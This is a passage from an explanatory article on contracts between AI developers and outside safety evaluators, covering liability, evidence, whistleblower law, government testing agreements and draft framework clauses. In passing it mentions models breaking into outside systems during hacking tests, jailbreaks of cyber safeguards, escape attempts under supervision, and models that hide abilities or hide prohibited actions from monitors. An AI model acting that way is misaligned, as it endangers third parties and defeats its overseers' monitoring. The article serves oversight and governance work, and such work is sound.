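|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator gives an uncapped indemnity | $2 million | $1.5 million, and closes | $1.5 million |
| Each side pays for its own share of fault | $1.45 million | $50,000 | $3.5 million |
| Evaluator's indemnity capped at $2 million | $1.95 million | $50,000 | $3 million |
| Evaluator's indemnity capped at its fee | $150,000 | $50,000 | $4.8 million |
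| Developer indemnifies the evaluator | Nothing | Nothing | $5 million |

The uncapped indemnity is a poor bargain even for the developer. The evaluator would owe the full $5 million but could pay only what its insurance and reserves cover. The developer would save $1.5 million compared with the $2 million cap, but it would put the evaluator out of business.

The insurer may also refuse to pay. Professional liability policies commonly exclude liability that the policyholder has only because it signed a contract, so a promise to cover the developer's share of the fault could be uninsured. Some also exclude deliberate acts or losses caused by AI, and an insurer might argue that an AI hacking test involves both. If the insurer paid nothing, the evaluator in the table would become insolvent even with the $2 million cap, which exceeds its reserves. The evaluator should therefore send the draft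 indemnity to its insurer before signing and get written confirmation of whether it is covered.

Many of these policies cover only claims made while the policy is in force, and the January incident came to light in August. An evaluator that let its policy lapse after finishing a job could have no cover when a claim is made, so the contract price should include several years of continued insurance.

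These risks grow with the number of runs. Anthropic's first search found six affected runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a job of 5,000 runs would have roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one break-in if the runs were independent. They weren't independent, since four of the six involved the same test and the same victim, and both companies have tightened their controls. Even so, an insurer given the per-run rate should ask how many runs the evaluator plans.

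A sensible compromise would have the developer cover third parties' claims arising from testing within the agreed scope, because it chose to build the model and can best afford the loss. The evaluator would pay for its own negligence, capped at what its insurance will cover. Neither would be protected from liability for its own deliberate wrongdoing, and courts often refuse to enforce such protection anyway. The evaluator should also check whether the cap applies to leaks, because developers often exclude breaches of confidentiality and most evaluators are more likely to face a claim over a leaked secret than over a hacked company. A separate, higher cap for leaks would be easier to insure than unlimited liability.

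The work order can reduce disputes over fault by stating who sets up the network, who checks it before each run, and who watches the logs. Since August, Anthropic has asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and the tester verifies this before every evaluation. The prompt includes the limits as instructions, and a monitor ends any run that goes beyond them. Testers should also have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test.

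These are good precautions, but a court can also judge the evaluator by them. An evaluator that agrees to them and then skips a check will find it hard to deny negligence. Irregular typically has 48–72 hours to complete an evaluation, so an evaluator should make sure the schedule leaves time for every check it promises.

### Records that a court can demand

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, including the risks they considered, the containment they relied on and who approved it. This record can help a company defend against a claim of recklessness, but it can also help the other side if it shows that an engineer raised the right concern and a manager overruled it.

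In a US lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and from outsiders, and a court can order an evaluator to hand over material even if the evaluator signed an NDA promising to keep it secret. Charnock and colleagues note that board minutes and incident reports may become open to such demands once a developer shares them, which could make the developer reluctant to share them.

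After an incident, the developer and evaluator may hold nearly all the evidence. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler notes that in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the party responsible for the break-in held the main record of it. Others soon want that record. Congressman Greg Casar wrote to Anthropic on 10 August, eleven days after its disclosure, and Casar (2026) complained in a second letter on 2 September that the company had not released the logs. That letter also asked Anthropic to publish METR's findings in full, two days after the company said it was still planning METR's review. A letter from one member of Congress isn't a subpoena, but a lawsuit or a committee investigation could lead to one.

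Contracts usually require an evaluator who receives a demand for the developer's information to tell the developer promptly where the law allows, give it time to object, and hand over only what the law requires. The developer can ask the court for a protective order, which restricts who may see the material. Such an order can protect trade secrets from competitors, but it won't stop the people suing from seeing damaging facts.

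Many NDAs also require the evaluator to delete everything when the job ends. But US courts require a party to preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit, and can penalise it for deleting that evidence. The deletion clause needs an exception for such evidence, preferably one that keeps it in secure storage with the developer or a neutral custodian.

Irregular wants organisations to agree in advance how they will share evidence such as model transcripts. Anthropic's own review shows why, since Anthropic and METR could have settled terms before they needed them. On 30 July Anthropic was already discussing an independent investigation with METR, which knew the company well, but a month later the two had still not announced an agreement. By the September update they had signed an eight-week agreement, extendable by mutual consent, that gives METR wide access to transcripts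 and permits employees to share confidential information.

### The Capital One ruling

A 2020 ruling gives lawyers a reason to hesitate over standing agreements. In March 2019 a hacker stole data on more than 100 million people from the American bank Capital One. The bank had been under contract with the security firm Mandiant since 2015, and in January 2019 it had bought 285 hours of help with any future incident.

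When Capital One discovered the theft in July, it hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton. The bank, the law firm and Mandiant then signed a new letter. Mandiant would do essentially the work described in the January order, on the same payment terms, but the law firm would direct the work and receive the report. Customers sued the bank and asked for the report.

In American law, the work product doctrine generally protects documents that a party prepares because of a lawsuit. The federal court in Virginia also asked whether the report would have existed in much the same form without the prospect of a lawsuit. Magistrate Judge John Anderson decided in May 2020 that Capital One had not shown otherwise and ordered it to produce the report. Judge Anthony Trenga upheld the order in June.

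The existing retainer weighed heavily against Capital One because it suggested that Mandiant would have investigated and reported on the theft anyway, but it did not decide the case alone. The new letter barely changed the work, and Capital One had paid the retainer as a business expense rather than a legal one. The bank also gave the report to about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountant, which suggested that it needed the report for ordinary business. Even with the retainer, the bank might have kept the report private if it had come from a truly separate legal investigation.

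Other cases support this reading. After a breach at the retailer Target, one team from Verizon investigated in the ordinary way while another helped Target's lawyers, and in 2015 a court protected most of the second team's work from disclosure. In 2021 the law firm Clark Hill claimed to have run two separate investigations of its own breach. The court found little sign that the ordinary one had produced any findings, and ordered the firm to hand over the report it had called legal work.

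*Capital One* gives AI evaluators little reason to refuse a standing agreement. An independent safety report is meant to inform the public or the company's management, so it probably wouldn't qualify for this protection even under a new contract. Trying to protect it could do more harm, since a report that the developer's lawyers direct and keep confidential is hardly independent, and publishing it could waive the protection anyway.

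The agreement should treat routine evaluation reports as documents that a court may read. Evaluators can state what they observed, how sure they are and what they didn't check, and leave questions of legal fault to lawyers. If the developer wants confidential legal advice after an incident, its lawyers should hire someone other than the evaluators under a separate contract, with different questions, a legal budget and a short list of readers. Even this protects only the advice and analysis, and a court can still demand the underlying logs.

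### What an NDA cannot forbid

Some disclosures are lawful whatever the contract says. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person can't be held liable under trade secret law for giving a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contracts with employees and individual contractors must mention this immunity. A company that leaves it out can still sue a person who leaks for other reasons, but can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act. A Securities and Exchange Commission rule also bars anyone from using a confidentiality agreement to stop a person from reporting possible securities violations to the commission.

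California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, protects developers' employees who are responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law, to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The developer can't forbid these reports by contract or retaliate against employees who make them. The protection covers the developer's own employees, so an embedded evaluator on METR's payroll would probably have to rely on other laws.

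The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive goes further, protecting contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees, and no agreement can waive its protections. Since August 2026 it has applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can report inside the company or to an authority. Going to the press has stricter conditions, such as an imminent danger to the public or an earlier report that led to no action in time. The directive covers breaches of certain EU laws, so it may not protect someone who reports an alarming finding that involves no breach.

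An access agreement should therefore state that nothing in it prevents anyone from reporting a suspected violation to an authority or requires them to tell the developer first. A clause that makes the evaluator warn the developer before any disclosure to a government works well for a subpoena, but it would expose a whistleblower. Charnock and colleagues warn that strict notice and review rules could delay reports or discourage people from making them.

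These American laws mainly protect people who go to a government body, a lawyer or a designated person inside the company. None of them clearly protects a developer's employee who takes a concern to an outside evaluator, which was part of the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals. The employee still needs written authority from the developer to have that conversation.

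## Agreements with government safety institutes

A developer's lawyers can negotiate secrecy, scope and publication with a government tester much as they would with METR or Apollo Research. But a government must also obey public-records laws, has other agencies that want to see the results, and holds powers over the developer that a testing agreement can't remove. In June 2026 the US government used one of those powers against two Anthropic models, although it had helped test their safeguards before launch.

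### What changes when the tester is a government

A US agency can sign only agreements that a statute allows. A promise from an official who lacks authority generally doesn't bind the government, even if a company relied on it, so the developer's counsel checks which law the agency is acting under and who may sign. CAISI, the US institute, started inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department laboratory, and appears to rely on NIST's general research powers. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that two congressmen introduced a bill in spring 2026 that would, among other things, formally authorise CAISI. Federal agencies also can't promise to cover unlimited future losses, because they may spend only what Congress has approved. They therefore can't grant the broad indemnity that evaluators usually request, or grant one to a developer.

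Under the US Freedom of Information Act, a federal agency must release its records to anyone who requests them, unless an exemption applies. Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the agency obtained from someone outside the government. The Supreme Court held in 2019 that information counts as confidential at least when its owner keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same, so a developer should get that promise in writing. The exemption is weaker for test results, since the agency produced those itself. A formal research agreement with a federal laboratory can keep some of these results secret for up to five years.

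When a test is classified, the government may know more about the model's failures than its developer does. A test of whether a model helps with nuclear weapons might use questions that the developer's engineers aren't cleared to read, so CAISI could tell them little more than that the model failed. Agreements can't waive classification, but the two sides can arrange security clearances for a few of the developer's staff before the first test.

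A developer also needs to know which other parts of the government will see its model. Institutes can share results with other governments too. In 2024 the UK institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its results with the US institute under an agreement between the two governments. A developer that had signed with only one institute would want its contract to cover what the other may do with the results.

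The hardest risk to deal with in a contract is that a voluntary tester becomes a regulator, or passes what it learns to one. NIST and the bureau that runs American export controls both answer to the Secretary of Commerce. A clause that stops NIST from using test results for enforcement might not stop the secretary from acting on the same concern through the export bureau.

### The American agreements from 2024 to 2026

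OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, with what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Each memorandum of understanding set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements didn't provide for public transparency about the testing or include every leading developer.

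The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complaining at the time that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The testing agreements continued after the renaming. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said that CAISI had renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. In Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, a spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda.

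Nobody has published the old and new texts side by side, so outsiders can't tell which clauses changed. The announcement gives some idea of the new priorities. It mentions national security throughout and says the government wants to understand, among other things, the state of international AI competition.

CAISI's evaluation record is the best available evidence that a government agreement can work as a standing agreement. By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Some of the 40 probably needed no agreement, since CAISI has also tested Chinese models that anyone can download. But it had announced agreements with only two developers before then, so it must have reused their terms many times, unless it had other, unannounced agreements. According to NIST, CAISI drafted the agreements to be flexible enough to respond rapidly as AI advances,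 but NIST gave no figure for how quickly a test can start.

The institute has been much less stable than its agreements. One director-designate lost the job within days, and the next, Chris Fall, was also gone by August. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented a new executive order. In June, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI resume publishing. In August, Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, asked the Commerce Department to justify the pause and the reported removal of documents about the testing agreements.

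Neither request seems to have worked. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that in November the institute still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research. By then it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News' *AP sources* (2026)). A developer that agreed in 2024 to share models with a standards laboratory may reasonably be unsure who now reads the results.

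### ARIA, a government agreement that anyone can read

The wording of CAISI's agreements isn't public, but NIST's six-page *Data Transfer Agreement* for another programme, ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), is public. In this research project, members of the public and trained testers talk to companies' chatbots in scenarios such as planning meals or discussing television programmes without giving away the plot. The stakes are far lower than in a test of an unreleased model's hacking skills, but the form shows which terms NIST was willing to offer as standard.

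| Question | CAISI's agreements with developers | ARIA agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Not public | Names the statutes that let NIST do this research |
| What the company provides | Models before and after release, often with fewer safeguards | Access to a chatbot that stays on the company's servers |
| Who takes part | CAISI, and evaluators from across government | NIST and its contractors |
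| Use in regulation | Not public | No testing for oversight, reporting or certification |
| Publication | Not public | NIST may publish the anonymised conversations and its analysis |
| Deletion | Not public | Within 60 days of the project's end, except one archive copy |
| Liability | Not public | Federal statutes decide |
| Leaving | Not public | Either side, on 30 days' notice |

Several of these terms would need little change to suit a test of an unreleased model. The exception to deletion is realistic because federal agencies must keep certain records. The clause on oversight addresses the fear that a research partner will become an inspector, but it describes the project's purpose and doesn't explicitly ban other agencies from using what NIST learns.

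A leading developer would probably refuse the ARIA form's publication clause. The form treats the chatbot's answers as non-proprietary and lets NIST release them, or share them with other companies in the project, at its own discretion. If a company leaves early, NIST can keep using the answers it already has. Developers often need to keep an unreleased model's answers secret because they reveal what the model can do.

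Companies are also not meant to edit the form themselves. The public version is a reference copy, and only NIST's Technology Partnerships Office issues copies for signature. A company can read every term in advance but still has to wait for that office. This delay is modest compared with negotiating an agreement from scratch. CAISI could get most of the same benefit by publishing a blank version of its own agreement.

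### The June 2026 order and its unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies, that created a second route for government testing. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. It works in three steps:

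1. A developer asks whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

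The 30 days therefore come before the release to partners, and the public may wait longer. The order requires "appropriate" terms on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and non-disclosure, but leaves officials to write them. That section of the order can't be read to authorize a compulsory licence. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't sue under it if officials took 45 days or leaked a result.

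Officials finished the framework on time but planned to share the details only with participating companies, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August. The companies at the White House briefing agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), while those that weren't invited had to guess what it involved. People briefed on the contents told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and excludes open models, but doesn't clearly define "state of the art" (*Scoop*, 2026). A smaller developer that wants to prepare its contracts in advance can't find out what it would have to sign, or whether its next model will be covered.

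The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued soon afterwards (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). On 30 October the government replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes the government's index of these records. The index lists the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July, and a draft of the executive order, which the government identified as the record on its legal authority. The other 28 records are messages telling AI companies which partners may have early access to a model.

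The earliest message is dated 25 June, about five weeks before the framework, so officials were apparently clearing partners before they had finished writing the rules.

The government refused, citing national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, legal advice, and commercial confidentiality, among other reasons. The confidentiality claim arose because the government had identified the partners from customer lists that companies gave it in confidence. No court appears to have ruled on these reasons. So far, the case should reassure a developer's lawyer who worries that a public-records request will expose company secrets. But the same exemptions also hide the rules the government applies and the names of the companies that benefit, which gives other people more reason to worry.

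### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The White House had already shown in the spring that it could influence a release without any agreement, when it asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to its Mythos model. Transformer pointed out that officials had no specific authority to block the release and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored them, though that would have worsened their already poor relationship.

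On 12 June, ten days after the president signed the executive order, the government directed Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic couldn't block only those users that quickly, so it switched both models off for all its customers. It complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had shown the government a way around Fable's safeguards. After reviewing the method, it thought the flaws exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

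The government and UK AISI had both helped test those safeguards in the weeks before launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the directive came after Amazon researchers discovered a narrower method. So there is no sign that Anthropic's cooperation with government testers supplied the evidence against it, though the cooperation didn't prevent the directive either.

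The legal basis was unclear at first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) said the government had probably used its power to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for exports that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. But according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, the letter cited a provision on interim controls for emerging technologies. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented because it covered foreigners anywhere in the world.

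That breadth matters for safety testing as well as for sales. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. Read literally, the directive would have stopped UK AISI's foreign staff and any foreign employees of American evaluators from using the models, even if their access agreements allowed it. An evaluator should know which of its staff could keep working under such an order.

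Lutnick withdrew the controls in a letter dated 30 June. They had lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). That is longer than most of the pre-release testing periods that developers have disclosed.

OpenAI had a similar but milder experience. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. Sam Altman called this "bad news". Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch.

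### What a voluntary agreement is worth after June

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a request is hardly voluntary when the government has just punished a competitor. The think tank is a longstanding critic of the administration, but the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June, describing the order as an involuntary approval system in practice.

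However, a separate Just Security analysis of the order argued that the administration couldn't lawfully create a licensing system without authority from Congress, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. This may well be right about a general system, but officials could use an existing export law against a single company, and they lifted the controls sooner than most lawsuits would have finished. OpenAI's case never produced an order that a court could review.

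Anthropic may also have been an unusual target. The Defense Department had designated it a supply chain risk in February and was fighting the company in court, so the June directive could partly reflect that dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that the dispute fully explains the directive.

An agreement with CAISI sets the terms for testing a model but doesn't assure the developer that it can release the model. The agreement can still be worth having, because government testers have classified knowledge and may find a dangerous flaw while there is time to fix it. A developer without an agreement is subject to the same export laws and has fewer government contacts. But developers' lawyers now have a stronger reason to limit what they share. CAISI often receives models with reduced safeguards, which are the most informative for testers but also the most likely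 to alarm an official deciding whether to restrict a release. If developers start to withhold these versions, the government will lose some of the knowledge its agreements were meant to provide. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

Pressure probably makes companies sign faster. They accepted the secret framework within about two months of the order, a short time for several large companies and agencies to reach an agreement. But a company that signs because it fears the alternative is in a poor position to negotiate terms on publication or onward sharing, and would find it hard to use a right to leave on 30 days' notice.

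In its June statement, Anthropic went further and supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases, as long as a statute sets out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with court review and compulsory disclosure. Under either proposal, a developer could at least tell its lawyers which findings might stop a launch.

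The agreements were more useful to the public when CAISI published its results. An unpublished test can still lead a company to fix a model, but outsiders have to take the company's word that it did.

### Britain's voluntary access

UK AISI has had to negotiate its access from the start. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers supported government testing before release, but they signed no contracts there specifying what they would share or when. Companies then asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the testers found a problem. A contract could have settled both questions. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the leading developers had still not given the institute access before release. Nick Clegg, then at Meta, objected to companies having to meet burdensome requirements in every country. About two months after the report, Anthropic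 provided Claude 3.5 Sonnet for testing.

Britain has since published broad, legally non-binding memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the detailed terms for testing particular models remain private. The institute is part of a government department, so Britain's freedom of information law applies to it. That law has exemptions for information received in confidence, commercial interests and national security, and officials must weigh some of them against the public interest in disclosure.

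UK AISI now gets access that few other organisations can. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, the institute was the notable exception on a list of American organisations given access. But that access can still fall short, according to the same article. UK AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak for the cyber safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI replied that it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed the fix, but UK AISI couldn't properly test the final version before release.

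Transformer concludes that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release. This is slightly unfair because there were other testers, but OpenAI had chosen them, and there was no published government check on the repaired safeguards. An agreement that gives a tester access to the model but no right to retest it after a fix can leave open the most important question, which is whether the fix worked. The testers also had no power to delay the launch to retest the model.

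### The European duty and the word "appropriate"

The European Union has gone furthest towards making outside evaluation mandatory. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice explains how to comply. Signing the code is optional, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the Act.

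Signatories agree to use qualified independent external evaluators as well as their own. The two main exceptions are when a company's model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, and when the company searched early for a suitable external evaluator but failed to appoint one. Companies must also give evaluators appropriate access, information and time.

The word "appropriate" does a lot of work here. As Charnock and colleagues explain in their paper on external access, the code allows it to mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, without saying what any of these involves. They propose a level of access for each:

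| Reading of "appropriate" | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Sends prompts and reads the answers, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a model with low risk |
| State of the art | Some view of the model's internals, with substantial information | A large improvement in abilities |
| More innovative | Full access to internals, including the ability to retrain the model, with comprehensive information | A step change, or a launch that depends on the result |

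These are the researchers' own suggestions, and a developer is free to argue for less. To check whether a new model hides its abilities during tests, an evaluator might want to retrain a copy and see whether it performs better. The developer's lawyer can reply that the model is a modest update, so prompting it is enough. Both are relying on the same word in the code, and they may negotiate its meaning for as long as two companies with no legal duty would negotiate a scope clause. The voluntary AEF-1 standard has a similar problem because it asks for "sufficient" technical access.

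A duty still settles whether the company will accept an outside test at all. Since willingness seems to matter more than drafting, a duty could shorten the whole process even if the lawyers then argued longer about the details. Because the code's default is 20 business days, a developer offering three also has to justify the difference.

The exception for a failed search could weaken this. A developer might offer terms that no serious evaluator would sign, such as a veto over publication or an uncapped indemnity, and then report that it could not appoint anyone. The European Commission would have to review contracts as well as models to decide whether the terms were reasonable. Publishing an example of acceptable terms would make that tactic much harder.

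The Commission has stronger powers under the Act for the cases it cares about most. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access by a deadline, including to source code. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't need an access agreement with the developer to make such a demand, although the outside experts would still need to agree terms with the Commission.

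There is little evidence yet on whether legal powers get evaluators access faster. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, but the Commission did not confirm until 1 June that it had reached an agreement for access (PPC Land, 2026). UK AISI, which has no comparable legal powers, already had access in April. This suggests that existing relationships work faster than legal powers, but the evidence is weak because the Commission couldn't yet impose fines and Anthropic had not released Mythos to the general public. A better test will come when a developer and an evaluator disagree about access to a model on sale in Europe and the Commission has to set a deadline.

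American law mostly does not require developers to use outside evaluators. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks, so a company can comply by reporting that none did. An Illinois bill introduced in 2026 would go further by requiring verification that companies follow their own safety policies. Disclosure takes a developer very little negotiating time, and it gives a reluctant developer a reason to sign an agreement before its next launch, even one that grants little access.

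## Drafting a standing agreement in advance

A standing agreement lets a developer and an evaluator settle most of their legal terms before either has a particular test in mind. They sign a framework once, then a short work order for each job. CAISI has probably reused its agreements with developers this way. Nobody has published a complete AI example, so anyone drafting one now has to assemble it from the terms of the 2026 agreements and from contracts in other fields.

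### GovAI's case for agreeing terms early

Charnock and colleagues make the fullest argument for settling terms in advance in their paper on embedded assessments, which the research organisation GovAI published on 21 September 2026. They want developers and evaluators to agree terms in four areas before an assessment begins: access, security and information handling, the evaluator's independence, and legal protection. An evaluator whose rights are already in a contract has less reason to fear that the developer will narrow its access after an unfavourable finding. In return, the developer can specify the safeguards it wants. Cybersecurity firms already agree rules of engagement with a client before they try to break into its systems.

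The paper also recommends contract templates, so that each pair of organisations doesn't have to draft from scratch. It leaves the templates to later work, so it gives a lawyer a good list of headings but no clauses. The paper notes that one-off reviews are the easiest to arrange, but that the next review may then need a completely new agreement.

Charnock and colleagues also warn that safe harbours, rules on compelled disclosure and protection for whistleblowers may make an agreement "more complex and costly to establish". Negotiations would probably take longer, though they don't say by how much. The likely delay is a reason to leave such clauses out of a contract that someone needs next week and to negotiate them in a quiet month, when no model is waiting. The paper has no data on how long AI contracts take, so its case rests on reasoning and on comparisons with other industries.

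### Which terms to settle first

The framework can fix the terms that are the same for every job. Other terms depend on facts that nobody knows yet, but both sides can predict the kinds of questions that will come up, so the framework can specify who decides, by when, and what happens if they miss the deadline. A few terms depend on a model that may not exist yet and have to wait for the work order.

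| Fix in the framework | Give a procedure | Leave to the work order |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy and its exceptions | Requests for more access | The model and version |
| Ownership of tests, reports and fixes | New staff | The hazard or question |
| Liability caps, insurance and safe harbour | Overruns and replacement versions | Computing power, and who pays for it |
| Grounds for redaction | Disputed redactions | Dates |
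| Editorial control and lawful reporting | How long to delay publishing a flaw | Any logs that contain personal data |

A clause saying that the parties "will agree it in good faith" later doesn't settle a disputed term, though lawyers who can't agree are often tempted to write one. Courts often refuse to enforce a bare agreement to agree. If the two sides can't settle how long the developer may delay publication, they should at least name the person who will decide.

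### The framework

The clauses below draw on terms that developers and evaluators have already accepted or proposed. A lawyer would have to adapt them to the law that governs the contract.

| Subject | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Secrecy | The Evaluator will keep the Developer's non-public information secret for two years. It will protect any trade secret that the Developer has identified in writing for as long as it remains one. |
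| Ownership | The Evaluator owns its tests and reports. The Developer may use the findings to fix its systems but may not train models on the test questions. |
| Liability | The Developer will cover third parties' claims from testing within a work order. The Evaluator will pay for its own negligence, up to the limit of its insurance. |
| Redaction | The Developer may remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. It may not remove a finding because the finding is unfavourable. |
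| Limits of the work | The Evaluator may publish what access it requested, what the Developer refused, and whether redactions affect its conclusions. |
| Lawful reporting | Nothing in this agreement stops anyone from reporting a suspected violation of law to an authority, or requires them to tell the Developer first. |
| Priority | If a work order conflicts with this framework, the framework applies. |

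The grounds for redaction are those Dario Amodei proposed, as Charnock and colleagues summarise them. "Commercially sensitive" needs a narrow definition, such as information that would materially help a competitor train or sell a model.

The priority clause prevents a common failure, in which someone adds a new secrecy term to a work order and the lawyers have to start their review again. The two sides should be able to change the framework's terms only through a separate amendment that both legal departments sign.

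It is harder to settle whether the developer must ever accept a work order. If it can refuse every job, the framework saves time only when the developer is already willing. The strongest reasonable term would require it to accept a minimum number of jobs a year, and an additional job after certain events. Charnock and colleagues suggest triggers such as a major increase in capability, a serious incident, or evidence that a safety control has failed. Outsiders can't see most of these events, so the developer would also have to promise to report them. A developer that won't accept any such duty could still agree to let the evaluator publish how many work orders it proposed and how many the developer refused.

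The framework should have a list of named staff attached, with more people on it than any one job needs. For a job that needs three people, an evaluator might put eight through the developer's security checks, have each sign a personal confidentiality form, and repeat the checks every year. This takes time that a small evaluator may not want to spend, but early vetting could shorten the wait between signature and first access.

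### The work order

Biologists have used a document of this kind since 1995. The University of Maryland's *UBMTA Implementing Letter* (2024) records one transfer of biological material between two institutions that have already accepted the same master agreement. The two scientists sign the letter and agree to follow the master agreement's terms. Someone must also certify that the recipient's institution has signed an unmodified copy of the master agreement, but an official of that institution has to do so only if the recipient scientist lacks the authority.

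An AI work order could fit on one page too. As an invented example:

- **Question:** Does the model hide prohibited actions from its monitor?
- **Model:** Checkpoint 3 of the model codenamed Heron, and any version that replaces it before launch.
- **Access:** API, written reasoning, and the monitor's logs from internal tests. No customer data.
- **People:** Three from the approved list, by name.
- **Dates:** 15 business days from the first successful login.
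- **Computing power:** Up to $60,000 of model use, which the developer provides.
- **Network:** The developer seals the test environment, and the evaluator checks it before each run.
- **Signatures:** The developer's head of safety testing and the evaluator's project lead.

The testing period starts at the first login, so a delay in providing the account doesn't shorten it. Including replacement versions lets the evaluator retest the model after a fix, which UK AISI couldn't properly do with GPT-5.5.

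The last line is probably the most important. If a work order still needs signatures from the general counsel and a vice-president, the evaluator will wait for both, however short the document is. The framework should give the head of safety testing written authority to sign any work order below a set cost and level of access. Work orders above either limit, such as those granting access to model weights, can go to an executive.

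### Deadlines and default answers

English and American contract law doesn't normally treat silence as acceptance of an offer, but two parties can agree in a signed contract that it will count as acceptance. A framework agreement can include such a clause so that a request doesn't stall when nobody replies. The deadlines here are only suggestions.

| Question for the developer | Deadline | If nobody answers |
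|---|---|---|
| Is this new staff member acceptable? | 3 business days after a clean security check | The person joins the approved list |
| Does the draft report contain secrets? | 10 business days | The evaluator may publish, except for details of unfixed security flaws |
| May the work run over? | 2 business days | It continues for up to half the original period |
| May the evaluator see something else that bears on its question? | 2 business days | A named executive decides the next day, and the evaluator may report the delay |
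| Does the developer accept this work order? | 5 business days | The silence counts as a refusal, which the evaluator may disclose |

Overruns are easy to foresee. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, they planned two days on site and needed six, according to Charnock and colleagues. OpenAI agreed to the extra visits, but another developer might not.

Silence can count as consent when the evaluator only needs the developer not to object. It works badly when the developer has to do something, such as create an account or open a database, because someone still has to do it after the deadline passes. Security teams are also unlikely to accept automatic access to sensitive systems. For these requests, the framework should send the question to someone senior and make the delay visible. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers grant any relevant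 request unless they have a specific reason to refuse, and that they share that reason with the evaluator.

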